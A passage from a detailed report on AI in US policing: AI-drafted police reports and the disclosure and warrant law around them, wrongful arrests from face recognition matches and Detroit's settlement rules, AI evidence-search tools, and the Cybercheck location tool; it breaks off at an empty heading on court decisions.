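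The county's prosecutors have circulated a longer notice in which the officer states that she used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that she supplied all the facts. That might be true if she typed detailed notes and asked for a tidier version, but it would usually be false for Draft One, which takes facts from the camera's audio and selects which to include. An officer who signed this notice under a Draft One report could be giving the defence a false statement about how she wrote it.

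### What the defence can obtain

If a case continues, the defence can ask for the records behind the report. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the defendant. Later cases extended this duty to evidence held by the police, even if the prosecutor has never seen it. Suppose the AI's first draft records a woman saying there were no threats, and the officer changes this to say there were. The prosecutor would have to disclose the draft if it could affect the outcome. Atstupenas warned the chiefs about such differences.

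*Generative Suspicion*, Resch's guide for defence lawyers, is based largely on Ferguson's article but recommends asking for much more, including the model's name and version, the instructions it received, rejected drafts, edit histories, logs and the feedback that officers give Axon. Officers can flag false statements and incorrect timelines in the company's quality survey, so Axon may know more about errors than the King County memo suggests.

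Green expects defendants to seek an AI tool's accuracy record, algorithms and training data, and prosecutors to have trouble obtaining them because vendors treat them as proprietary. A prosecutor who cannot get the tool's error rates may have to spend time arguing over whether the defence is entitled to them.

Other records may no longer exist. Resch argues that a missing draft could justify excluding evidence, telling the jury to assume the draft would have helped the defendant, or even dismissing the case. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that losing evidence that might have helped the defendant violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith. Resch therefore overstates the federal constitutional rule when he writes that courts have long allowed such remedies for negligent loss, though some states give defendants more protection. A department that never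 had the option to save drafts would have a good defence under *Youngblood*, while one that left Axon's retention feature off would have to explain that choice. Even then, a wish to save staff time may not amount to bad faith.

### Cross-examination and the officer's record

At trial, a defence lawyer can ask an officer whether she or the software wrote a particular sentence in her report. If the sentence says a man raised his fist but the footage shows his hands at his sides, the officer has to explain either why she described something that did not happen or why she signed a report in which the software did.

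Resch also passes on questions from Ferguson that the lawyer can ask the officer, including what she consulted when she checked the draft, how long she spent comparing it with the recording, what discrepancies she found and which passages she changed. An officer who made her own notes before seeing the draft can answer from them, but one who skimmed the text may have to admit it, particularly if the log shows that she signed two minutes after requesting the draft.

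A saved draft can help either side. It can show that a false sentence came from the software, which makes deliberate lying by the officer less likely. But it also shows that she failed to correct the sentence, even though she signed a statement that she had reviewed the report in detail.

An error in an AI-drafted report can affect the approving officer's later cases. Many prosecutors keep a Brady list, a record of officers whose credibility the defence could challenge. Green writes that a prosecutor who learns of such an error may have to flag the officer and tell defendants in the officer's future cases, even if the mistake was honest. Prosecutors may then stop calling the officer as a witness, which can end a police career. Offices differ in how they treat honest mistakes, so one overlooked sentence will not always have these consequences.

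Officers therefore have a strong personal reason to read their drafts closely, but it will motivate them less if they rarely see anyone discover an error.

### False statements in search warrants

An AI-drafted narrative can also end up in an application for a search warrant. The officer swears to a written statement, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause without the suspect there to dispute it.

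In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court set out how a defendant can challenge the affidavit later. He must first offer substantial evidence that it contained a false statement, that the officer made the statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the judge needed it to find probable cause. If he does, he gets a hearing. If he then proves his case, the court removes the false statement and throws out the evidence obtained with the warrant only if the remaining facts would not have justified it.

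Suppose an officer swears in an affidavit for a house search that a neighbour saw the suspect carry a rifle inside. On the recording, the neighbour says he saw a long box. The software wrote "rifle", and the officer did not notice the error. The defendant can prove the statement false by playing the recording, and without the rifle there may be little reason to search. But he still has to show that the officer was at least reckless, because *Franks* gives no remedy for negligence or an innocent mistake.

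Proving recklessness is the main obstacle for a defendant who wants to challenge a hallucination. Many federal courts treat an officer as reckless if she seriously doubted a statement or had obvious reasons to doubt it. Automation bias helps the prosecution under this test because an officer who trusts the software too much has no doubts. The officer's best argument is that she read the draft, believed it and made an ordinary mistake.

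Whether *Franks* helps the defendant depends on how the officer reviewed the draft. If she certified that she had checked it in detail but never read it, she knew the certification was false, and a court could call that reckless. The defendant's case is stronger if her department had warned her about invented weapons or she had already corrected one in a draft that week. If she read the draft carefully but misremembered the conversation, *Franks* will probably not help him.

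A sheriff's deputy in Spokane County, Washington, copied another deputy's words into a warrant application without attribution, so he claimed to have observed things he had not seen. Judge Aimee Maurer responded by throwing out the blood-test evidence in the drunk-driving case, according to Inlander's *Spokane deputy copy and pasted in search warrant*. The case did not involve AI, but text from a language model could create the same problem. The comparison is imperfect because the deputy presumably knew that he was copying a colleague's observations, while an officer reading an AI draft may sincerely believe that it describes her own.

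#### One mistake or a pattern

*Herring v. United States* (2009) is less favourable to defendants on individual mistakes but may help them if a department makes the same mistake repeatedly. Police in Alabama arrested Bennie Herring because a neighbouring county's computer listed a warrant for him. The county had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier but had not updated its records. Officers searched him and his truck and found drugs and a gun. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence by five votes to four because the mistake was isolated negligence. The majority wrote that courts should exclude evidence to deter deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or "in some circumstances recurring or systemic negligence".

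A prosecutor could compare an overlooked hallucination to the outdated warrant, arguing that one officer missed one sentence and that throwing out the evidence would do little to make other officers more careful.

A defendant could reply that the department is also responsible for the officer's mistake. Suppose its leaders switched off the planted errors, never audited a report, and knew that the software sometimes invented weapons. If invented weapons kept appearing in reports, the department's negligence would no longer look isolated. The majority in *Herring* noted that it might be reckless for officers to rely on a warrant system with demonstrated systemic errors, and a lawyer could apply the same reasoning to a drafting tool.

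This is the better argument if the defence can prove a pattern, but a court might still reject it. *Herring* concerned a records mistake, and a court might refuse to extend its remark about systemic negligence to an affidavit, since under *Franks* a negligent misstatement is not enough to challenge one. The defendant also needs evidence from other cases. If a department wrote 10,000 reports a year and 2 per cent contained a serious error, 200 reports would be affected, but each defendant would normally see only his own. If the department saved no drafts and carried out no audits, he would have difficulty finding evidence of the other errors.

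Public defenders could pool the errors they find across cases. A judge could also give weight to a department's decision not to look for errors despite clear warnings. Otherwise, departments that never check would be safer from this argument than departments that audit honestly and record what they find.

### Ferguson's "generative suspicion"

*Franks* and *Herring* deal with false statements that somebody discovers. Ferguson is also concerned with how AI might change the facts that police use to justify stops, searches and arrests, a result he calls "generative suspicion". Traditionally, an officer establishes suspicion by describing in detail what she noticed. A language model might instead supply facts or legal wording because they usually appear in similar reports.

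A stop can be unlawful because the officer had no good reason for it, and her report might reveal this by giving only a vague reason. Software that fills the gap with typical details could make the same stop look lawful. Software could also misreport consent. In Green's example, a passenger agrees to a car search but the owner refuses. If the draft says the owner agreed, a judge may wrongly conclude that the search was voluntary.

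Ferguson contrasts two views of what police reports are for. On the narrow, practical view, a report records enough information for a case to proceed, and a competent AI draft may do that well. On the broader view, writing the report also makes an officer account for her use of power. Having her edit an AI draft instead may weaken that accountability.

He adds that paperwork discourages unnecessary arrests, so if software makes reports easier to write, officers may arrest people they would otherwise have let go. Green makes a similar argument about officers filing too many reports, but also cites the Manchester trial's finding that Draft One saved no measurable time. These points are hard to reconcile. If reports take as long as before, each arrest still takes up as much of an officer's time, though officers may make more arrests if the work feels easier.

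Mary Fan, reviewing Ferguson's article for Jotwell, points out that police reports were formulaic long before AI, with officers reusing standard paragraphs and changing only the names, dates and a few details. This weakens any comparison between AI drafts and an ideal report in which an officer carefully reconstructs events. But a lack of evidence is often easy to see in a bad human report, as it was in the stop narratives in Abrams and Choi's study, and a detailed AI narrative could hide it.

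### The footnote in Chicago

The federal case in Chicago involved a much cruder use of AI. In November 2025, US District Judge Sara Ellis issued a 223-page opinion about immigration agents' use of force against protesters and others. A two-sentence footnote described body-camera footage in which an agent gave ChatGPT a brief description and several images, then asked it to compile a narrative for a use-of-force report. Ellis wrote that this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain the inaccuracies in their reports, according to The Independent's *Judge's footnote on immigration agents using AI raises accuracy and privacy concerns*.

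She had already found discrepancies between official accounts and the footage, so an agent's use of AI was not her only reason for rejecting the agents' version. She did not establish that ChatGPT had caused any particular false statement. Adams told The Independent that giving the program so little information amounted to begging it to invent facts. One sentence and a few pictures could not convey the officer's own perceptions, to which courts give great weight.

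The Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals later vacated Ellis's preliminary injunction because the dispute had become moot. It did not decide whether she was right about ChatGPT. Her footnote is not a binding rule on police reports, but defence lawyers can cite it as an example of a judge treating AI use as a reason to doubt an officer.

### Cases that end in a plea

Most cases that end in conviction never reach the cross-examination that Clark and Atstupenas feared, because the defendant pleads guilty instead of going to trial. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the Supreme Court said that guilty pleas accounted for 97 per cent of federal convictions and 94 per cent of state convictions.

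A report may be checked even when the case ends in a guilty plea. A defence lawyer may watch the footage before negotiating, find an error and get a charge dropped. A judge may question the narrative at a first hearing, as Fenzel did. But a defendant in jail may accept a plea offer within days to go home, before his lawyer has watched the footage or asked for the drafting log.

A defendant may have no constitutional right to some of the relevant records before he pleads guilty. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose, before a guilty plea, material that only challenges a witness's credibility. A log showing that an officer signed her draft too quickly to have read it could fall into that category. State discovery rules may require earlier disclosure, but the defendant's lawyer still has to use the records.

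In many cases, the prosecutor who makes the plea offer is the last official likely to examine the police report. Prosecutors could require police to label AI-drafted reports and send the footage with them, then watch the parts that support the charge before making an offer. For a charge based on a threat, that might take only a few minutes.

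## Face recognition and the rule that a match is only a lead

Police had face recognition, and a rule that someone must check its results, years before they could buy software to write reports. Detroit acquired its system in 2017 and adopted its first written policy in 2019, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. Like most such policies, it treated a match as an investigative lead, not grounds for an arrest. Face recognition has the longest record of any AI police tool that depends on human review, and journalists and courts have since documented how detectives used their leads.

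### From a photograph to an arrest

A search begins with a probe image, which is a picture of the person police want to identify, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a string of numbers and compares them with the numbers for every photograph in a database. Many databases hold mugshots, some add driving licence photos, and the company Clearview AI searches pictures it has collected from the web. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software lists the photographs with the highest scores as candidates.

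A similarity score is the software's own measure of how alike two pictures are. It is not the probability that they show the same person, so a score of 99 per cent does not mean a 1 per cent chance of error. In Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, a former security guard at a casino in Reno, Nevada, describes up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100 per cent. He said close to half of the alerts were false, while the casino's security director said about 10 per cent were.

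An analyst then looks through the candidates and picks one, or decides that none is good enough. Jennifer Coulson, a trained examiner for the state of Michigan, went through hundreds of candidates looking for a man who had stolen watches from a Detroit shop. She picked Robert Williams, who was innocent, and later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern" and the thickness of his lips, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Automation bias may affect this step too. The Post cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to make false matches with prints at the top of a computer's list.

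The analyst sends the chosen name to a detective, who is supposed to look for independent evidence, such as phone records, DNA or proof that the person was in town. If that evidence amounts to probable cause, she can ask for an arrest warrant. In some departments the detective runs the search herself, so nobody else reviews the choice of candidate.

### Why a large database produces lookalikes

A hypothetical example shows why it matters that a detective checks each match. A police force searches 250,000 mugshots with software that wrongly lists one innocent person in 50,000, so each search lists five innocent people on average. The culprit's mugshot is in the database for half of the searches, and the software always lists him when it is. Over 100 searches, the software will list about 50 culprits and 500 innocent people, so each candidate has a one in eleven chance of being the culprit.

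The analyst can improve on those odds by comparing faces. But even if she picks the culprit every time he is on the list, she will name an innocent person in the other 50 searches unless she is willing to give the detective no name. With a database ten times larger, each list would have about 50 strangers, and the closest of them would probably look more like the culprit than the closest of five. The mistakes are convincing because the innocent person at the top of the list resembles the culprit more than almost anyone else in the database.

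More accurate software would produce fewer false matches, but it could not find a culprit whose photograph is not in the database. On every lead, the Detroit police now print a warning that any result "will always be false" in that situation.

Poor images make errors more likely. The software performs almost perfectly in laboratory tests with clear photographs. But Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that no independent researchers have tested it the way police use it, with surveillance stills and an officer choosing from a list. Some programs also make more mistakes with some groups. In federal tests in 2019, the worst of them were up to 100 times as likely to misidentify Asian and Black people as they were to misidentify white men. Those results are seven years old and varied widely between products.

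### Two arrests, step by step

Christopher Gatlin's case began with a beating on a train platform near St. Louis, Missouri. The victim, a security guard named Michael Feldman, had a brain injury and remembered almost nothing. Detective Matthew Shute had blurry video from a camera on a parked bus. He took a still in which a hood and a surgical mask hid much of one attacker's face. He then used face recognition software to compare it with more than 250,000 local mugshots, although the software's manual called for a high-quality image. The software listed several people. Shute settled on Gatlin, a father of four with no apparent link to the scene. Gatlin's photograph was in the database because of earlier arrests.

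Under the city's policy, results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision. For corroboration, officers showed Feldman six photographs, and he pointed to someone other than Gatlin. A detective then asked him to think about the attacker's complexion and to picture two of the men in a stocking cap, and he picked Gatlin. Police had no other evidence when they filed a complaint, in which they told the court only that Gatlin "has been identified". Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. In February 2024 a judge threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

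In spring 2025, a woman used stolen identities to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. The Fargo police had no face recognition software, so they relied on a match that the West Fargo police obtained from Clearview AI. The match was to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother who lived roughly 1,200 miles away in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

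Her lawsuit alleges that the probe image was the photograph on a forged identity card, not a frame from the banks' cameras, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, citing Fox News. If the thief had put another woman's picture on the card, even a correct match would have led the police to an innocent person.

The suit also says that Detective Lucas Heck did not check Lipps's travel or bank records and ignored her neck tattoo, which the woman in the footage did not have. US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting. By the time prosecutors dismissed all eight charges on 24 December, she had lost her home and her car. The West Fargo police had reportedly looked at the same match and decided against seeking charges because nothing corroborated it.

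In March 2026, Fargo officials admitted investigative errors, but in its answer to the lawsuit the city denies that it violated her rights. The city maintains that Heck used the match alongside other methods and did not present it as a positive identification. It concedes that the police department had no written policy on face recognition and gave no training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

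If Lipps's account is right, two neighbouring departments had the same match, and only the one with a written policy of treating matches as leads declined to act on it. This is only weak evidence for such policies, because St. Louis had a policy too.

### How often police break the rule

The Post identified 75 departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 17 of those 40 had too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the remaining 23 departments had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

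So nearly two thirds of the departments had broken the rule at least once. The Post could not say in what share of arrests police broke it, and departments that keep detailed records may differ from the rest.

Florence, Kentucky, was one of the 15, with four such arrests. The local prosecutor told the Post he trusted officers to use their common sense. In January 2025, officers in Florida arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Nebraska resident, on a warrant from Florence over a fraudulent cheque. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* recounts how Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through face recognition and accepted the mugshot it returned. In the criminal complaint, he attributed the photograph only to investigative tools. Under the department's policy, a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. A grand jury still indicted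 Osorio, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had been at work in Nebraska.

#### The count of wrongful arrests

In January 2025, the Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face recognition match. Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the ACLU, listed 14 in April 2026, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reported 15 in June. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put the number at 16 or more.

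These lists cover slightly different cases. The Post included Jason Vernau, a customer whom Miami police accused of cashing a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software had correctly identified him, but a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500. The ACLU's April list omits both Vernau and Osorio.

Several of the arrests added since early 2025 took place before the Post published its count, so the doubling doesn't mean that police are making mistakes twice as fast. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma went to jail in June 2021, and the ACLU added her to its list almost five years later. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) found that police seldom tell defendants that they used the software, so other wrongful arrests probably remain unknown.

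Seven of the people in the Post's eight cases were Black. More of the recently discovered cases involve white people, including Kimberlee Williams. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) describes a similar case in Britain, in which a police system produced a false match. Government scientists had found that the system was more likely, in some circumstances, to mismatch Black and Asian people.

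### Why a line-up does not confirm a match

Detectives in most of these cases tried to confirm the match, but many did so by relying on facial resemblance again. At least seven of the wrongful arrests on the ACLU's list followed a photo line-up that included the person the software had found.

A line-up is useful when police suspect someone for reasons other than his appearance, such as his fingerprints on a window. If he is innocent, there is no reason for him to look more like the culprit than the five other people in the line-up, known as fillers. But if police found him through a face search, he is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit, and the fillers probably look less like the culprit than he does. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post about witnesses in this situation that "of course they're going to pick him".

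A witness's good memory doesn't protect an innocent suspect who looks like the culprit. A witness who remembers the culprit's face well will be drawn to the lookalike and may be confident in the choice, whereas one who remembers nothing and guesses among six photographs has a one in six chance of picking the suspect.

Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, was the victim of such a line-up. In 2024 police in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's. A face search using grainy photographs returned Dillon as a match, and a restaurant employee picked him out of a line-up. His lawyers say the police did not tell the court that an employee had called the culprit a regular customer, or that a search of licence plate cameras had not found Dillon's car near the restaurant.

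Asking another officer to compare the photographs has the same weakness. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator emailed a picture of a fraudster to a list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with her name. Detectives in Maryland thought the two women looked alike. The investigator told the first county's police that the identification came from face recognition, but told police in two other counties only that someone had recognised her as a suspect in the first county's case. Those two counties' police could easily have mistaken this for independent suspicion, although it came from the same search.

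Officers who are convinced by a match can also explain away strong evidence against it. In Reno, the casino's system matched a truck driver, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned. Killinger's government-issued driving licence had a different name on it from the banned man's, but the arresting officer suggested that an accomplice at the motor vehicle department might have supplied the licence. A detective who later watched footage of the banned man saw at once that he was not Killinger, and court records show that her superiors told her not to write a report saying so.

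In other cases, the suspect's appearance contradicted the match. According to Yu and Wessler, Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted.

### What Detroit changed

Detroit is the best test of whether stricter rules help, because it tried weaker ones first. Its 2019 policy said that a match was only a lead, and required an analyst to verify each match and a supervisor to approve it. In February 2023, Detroit police still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, based on a match and a line-up.

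The police chief, James White, responded that August by banning images derived from face recognition from photo line-ups and requiring two captains to review warrants, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. Robert Williams's lawsuit then made rules like these enforceable. He had spent four years pursuing the city over his arrest, which followed a line-up shown to an employee who had not seen the theft. Detroit paid him $300,000 and agreed to the terms in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). The main ones are these:

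- Officers may search only for suspects in homicides, robberies, sexual assaults, aggravated assaults and serious home invasions.
- A second examiner and a supervisor must sign each lead. The lead report must describe any faults in the probe image and how many other photographs of the same person are in the database.
- A supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect before anyone holds a line-up. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the photographs must not know which one is the suspect.
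- Officers may not arrest anyone, or request a warrant, on a match alone or on a match plus a line-up. They need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders.
- The lead report must accompany any warrant request, and prosecutors must receive the forms whenever they file charges.

The count of other photographs is a useful addition because it can give a reason to doubt a match. If the database holds eight pictures of a man and the software listed only one, the other seven did not resemble the probe image closely enough to be listed.

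Two of these rules would have protected Williams. The list of crimes does not include shoplifting, though that limit dates from 2019, and the employee was not an eyewitness. Woodruff's case would have passed both tests, because carjacking counts as robbery and the victim had seen the robber, so her protection would have depended on the requirement for independent evidence.

The settlement also requires training for four years, and a federal judge can enforce the terms until June 2028. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) called the terms the best practices in the country for departments that insist on using face recognition, though the group would still prefer that police stop using it.

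#### Results since the settlement

Detroit police ran 28 face recognition searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 total was 91 per cent lower than the 2023 total, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. According to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025), the nine searches produced one lead, and none broke the department's policy. The ACLU's April 2026 list includes no Detroit arrest after Woodruff's.

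Examiners also seem to have become more willing to report no possible match. In 2020, 60 per cent of 115 requests produced one. If examiners still found possible matches at that rate, nine searches would produce at most one only about four times in 1,000. But the images in 2025 may have been worse, and the department may have counted possible matches differently in 2020.

Most of the benefit so far probably comes from running fewer searches. The stricter review has handled only one lead in a year, which is far too few to show how well it catches false ones. Detroit also cannot show what it has lost by searching less. It told BridgeDetroit that it had no figures on how often face recognition had led to an arrest or conviction.

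The settlement gave the department 180 days to review every arrest and warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that had no independent support. A spokesperson confirmed in 2026 that the department had completed the review, but did not immediately provide a summary of the findings. Outsiders already knew of three wrongful arrests by the department, and the findings would show how often detectives broke the earlier lead-only rule.

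### State laws and city bans

Outside Detroit, the lead-only rule is often just department policy, and an officer who breaks it may face no legal consequences. The ACLU of Maryland points out that in most of the known wrongful arrests, police had received the standard warning about relying on a match. It argues that the warning does not work unless the rules also define what counts as other evidence. For example, a detective who believes that a line-up is independent evidence can break the rule without realizing it.

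Indiana law includes a protection similar to Detroit's against warrants based only on a face recognition match and a line-up. At least 15 states restrict or regulate police use of face recognition, according to BridgeDetroit, but the United States has no national standard.

Fewer states require disclosure. In January 2025 the Post counted seven with laws that explicitly required police or prosecutors to reveal that they had used face recognition. New Jersey, for example, requires notice to defendants. Gatlin's public defender, Brooke Lima, had never heard of police using the technology until she saw it in his police report. What she learned about it helped her challenge the identification, but he was already in jail by then. Disclosure can prevent an arrest only if it reaches the judge who signs the warrant, as it does under Detroit's rule that officers attach the lead report.

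Federal courts may supply a minimum standard. In November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against Kilmer. He wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and it does not bind courts elsewhere. Osorio's case also involved no line-up. It is harder to say whether a match and a line-up together can amount to probable cause. The ACLU argued in Woodruff's lawsuit that they cannot.

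More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have gone further and banned police from using face recognition. Police in Austin and San Francisco got round their cities' bans by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*, a summary of the Post's findings. A ban therefore has to cover requesting searches elsewhere and acting on the results, as well as owning or operating the software, and someone has to check officers' emails and case files for such requests. Rules that fall short of a ban have the same gap, since the searches that led to Lipps and Kimberlee Williams both took place outside the departments that sought the warrants.

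### The cases that police solved

Police object that a list of wrongful arrests leaves out the crimes that face recognition helped to solve. The Michigan State Police warn that without it, examiners would have to compare images by hand, investigations would be slow and costly, and the public would be at greater risk. Researchers cited by Biometric Update argue that the technology speeds up arrests and deters crime. The trade publication has also argued, in a commentary on the Post's findings, that lax police work is as much to blame as the software.

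The objection is partly right. Calculating an error rate from sixteen wrongful arrests requires the number of searches, which is probably large. For its 2024 investigation, the Post obtained records from departments in 15 states covering more than 1,000 criminal investigations, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. Clearview, just one vendor, has told investors that 3,100 departments use its product.

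But the number of solved cases is just as uncertain. One of the four people whom Florence police arrested without corroboration pleaded guilty, and police would count that case as solved. That person may well have been guilty, but police would also count a case as solved if an innocent person accepted a plea offer to get out of jail.

The solved cases are also a stronger argument against banning searches than against requiring corroboration. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used face recognition and then gathered phone location data and social media posts, and prosecutors won more than 1,200 convictions. Those cases suggest detectives can follow the lead-only rule and still solve crimes, at least when they have federal resources and suspects who posted about what they did. A city detective with a blurry still of a thief may find no other evidence,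 and Detroit's rules would then require her to leave the case unsolved.

Police departments could provide better evidence by recording the outcome of every search. Detroit's lead form already has boxes for the other evidence that supported an arrest, such as a DNA match or phone records. If the department also recorded how each case ended, it could report how many leads were right, how many pointed to innocent people, and which kinds of evidence exposed the mistakes.

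## AI tools that search and summarise evidence

A face recognition search gives a detective a short list of photographs to compare with the original picture. Police also buy AI tools for evidence that nobody has time to go through, such as months of jail calls, the footage from every camera at a scene, or boxes of paper from an old case. The detective can check the material these tools show her, but usually not what they left out.

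### From a pile of recordings to an answer

A typical tool first converts the evidence to text by transcribing calls and camera audio and reading scanned pages, then divides the text into short passages. When a detective asks a question, the software retrieves the passages that look most relevant, and a language model writes an answer from them. Some products also search video images for things such as a red car, or link records that seem to concern the same person, phone or address.

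Each step can lose evidence. If the speech recognition software mistranscribes a nickname, a search for that nickname will not find the call. If the software passes only the 20 most relevant passages to the language model and the crucial one ranks 30th, the model will write its answer without it. An answer of "no mention of a gun" may therefore mean only that no passage about a gun reached the model.

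Several companies besides Truleo and Axon sell such tools. Mark43's software serves more than 300 public safety agencies, and its BriefAI tool summarises case information for investigators and supervisors. The company told Stateline that dozens of agencies were using, testing or evaluating its AI features, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner* reports that Oklahoma City's police are among 35 agencies in the early stages of adopting Longeye, a product for detectives that its maker also markets to prosecutors and defence lawyers.

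One of the better-documented uses is in Cape May County, New Jersey, where the Middle Township Police Department (2023) announced in May 2023 that it would use an AI service called Vollee in the case of Mark Himebaugh, an 11-year-old boy who disappeared in 1991. The department hoped the software would find connections in the evidence that people had overlooked. Thirty-four years after he vanished, the case was still unsolved and the authorities were again asking the public for information (Smith, *34 Years Later, Authorities Renew Call for Information*).

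This is only weak evidence against the software, because the file may not contain the answer. But it shows that results from real cases are a poor way to judge such a tool, because when a search finds nothing, nobody can tell from the result whether there was nothing to find or the software missed it.

### Why omissions are hard to catch

An officer who reviews a draft report was at the scene and may remember what the draft left out, but a detective who reads a summary of 400 hours of jail calls did not hear the calls. She also cannot check the summary by listening to them all, which is why she bought the software.

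The amount of material can be enormous. In a year-long trial of body cameras in London, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of footage. One person watching for eight hours a day would need more than four years to see it all. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers in Rochester, New York, worked with 1,225 video files from the city's police, which averaged about an hour and a half each.

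They also found that officers' speech was often clear, because officers wear the microphone, while the software had more trouble separating civilians' speech and overlapping voices. A search of the transcripts is therefore more likely to miss the words of a suspect or witness than those of an officer. In a preliminary check of 20 transcripts, the researchers compared two sizes of the same open-source speech recogniser. On average, more than a third of the words in each version's transcript were missing from the other's. These were small models, and commercial products may do much better, but the results of a keyword search can clearly depend on which transcript it uses.

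A detective can estimate how much a search missed by checking a sample of what it rejected. Lawyers in large civil cases do this when they use software to sort documents. Suppose the software searches 10,000 jail calls and flags 200. The detective plays all 200 and finds 20 that matter. She then plays a random 300 of the other 9,800 and finds none that matter.

As with an accuracy audit of reports, a clean sample is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if 98 of the rejected calls mattered, she would have about a 1 in 20 chance of drawing a sample that contained none of them, so she cannot confidently rule out that the software missed more important calls than it found. Reviewing the sample alone would take her 75 hours if each call lasts 15 minutes.

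Andrew Ferguson, the law professor, has a related worry about tools that combine many sources of data. He told Stateline that police may ask such a tool for the most likely suspect and then "work backwards to see if it's accurate". A detective who starts with a name may never look for evidence about anyone else.

### Cybercheck

Cybercheck is an example of a tool whose answers police could not trace back to their sources. Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold the service to American police for as little as $309 a case. A detective entered some details, often years after the crime, and the system returned a report that placed a suspect at a location. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the process was fully automatic and used only public data. The system supposedly combined a person's names, email addresses and phone numbers into a "cyber profile", then worked out which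 wireless devices that profile had contacted.

Experts doubted that public data could show when a phone had contacted a wireless network. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, said in Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) that an analyst would have to intercept the signal or obtain logs from the phone or the network.

#### The wrong date

In August 2020, gunmen in Akron, Ohio, killed a 20-month-old boy. Police suspected Phillip Mendoza, but phone and Google location data obtained by warrant did not place him at the scene. Two years later, a Cybercheck report placed him there, with a stated accuracy of 93.13 per cent.

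Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the police had apparently entered the wrong date. Cybercheck's report placed Mendoza at the scene on 20 August, but the shooting was on 2 August. Cybercheck later produced a second report with the right date, but with the same devices, time of day and accuracy figure as the first. The company stood by both reports and said it was not uncommon for a person to be in the same place on another day. The reports matched so exactly that it seems much more likely the result did not depend on the date.

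Malarcik asked for a hearing at which a judge would decide whether the evidence was reliable enough for a jury. Two days before the hearing, the prosecutors decided not to use the report. They also withdrew Cybercheck reports in three other cases. Mendoza later pleaded guilty, so this is not a case of the software implicating an innocent man, but the report would have looked just as convincing if he had been innocent.

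#### No supporting records

Cybercheck did not keep the data behind its conclusions. Saving the pages and records behind one finding would have taken very little space, and would have let a defence expert check how the system linked an email address to Mendoza. Mosher testified that nobody could realistically store everything the system searched because it amounted to zettabytes (one zettabyte is more than a trillion gigabytes), but an expert would not need all of it.

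In Texas, prosecutors dropped a Cybercheck report halfway through a hearing, before the defence had cross-examined Mosher. The report relied on a wireless printer near the crime scene, but by then nobody could find the printer. The jury convicted the defendant on other evidence. In Colorado, investigators working for the defence lawyer Eric Zale checked Mosher's statement that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases. Prosecutors in Canada said he had not. Another lawyer found that a university peer review Mosher had mentioned never happened, according to The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*.

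#### What the courts decided

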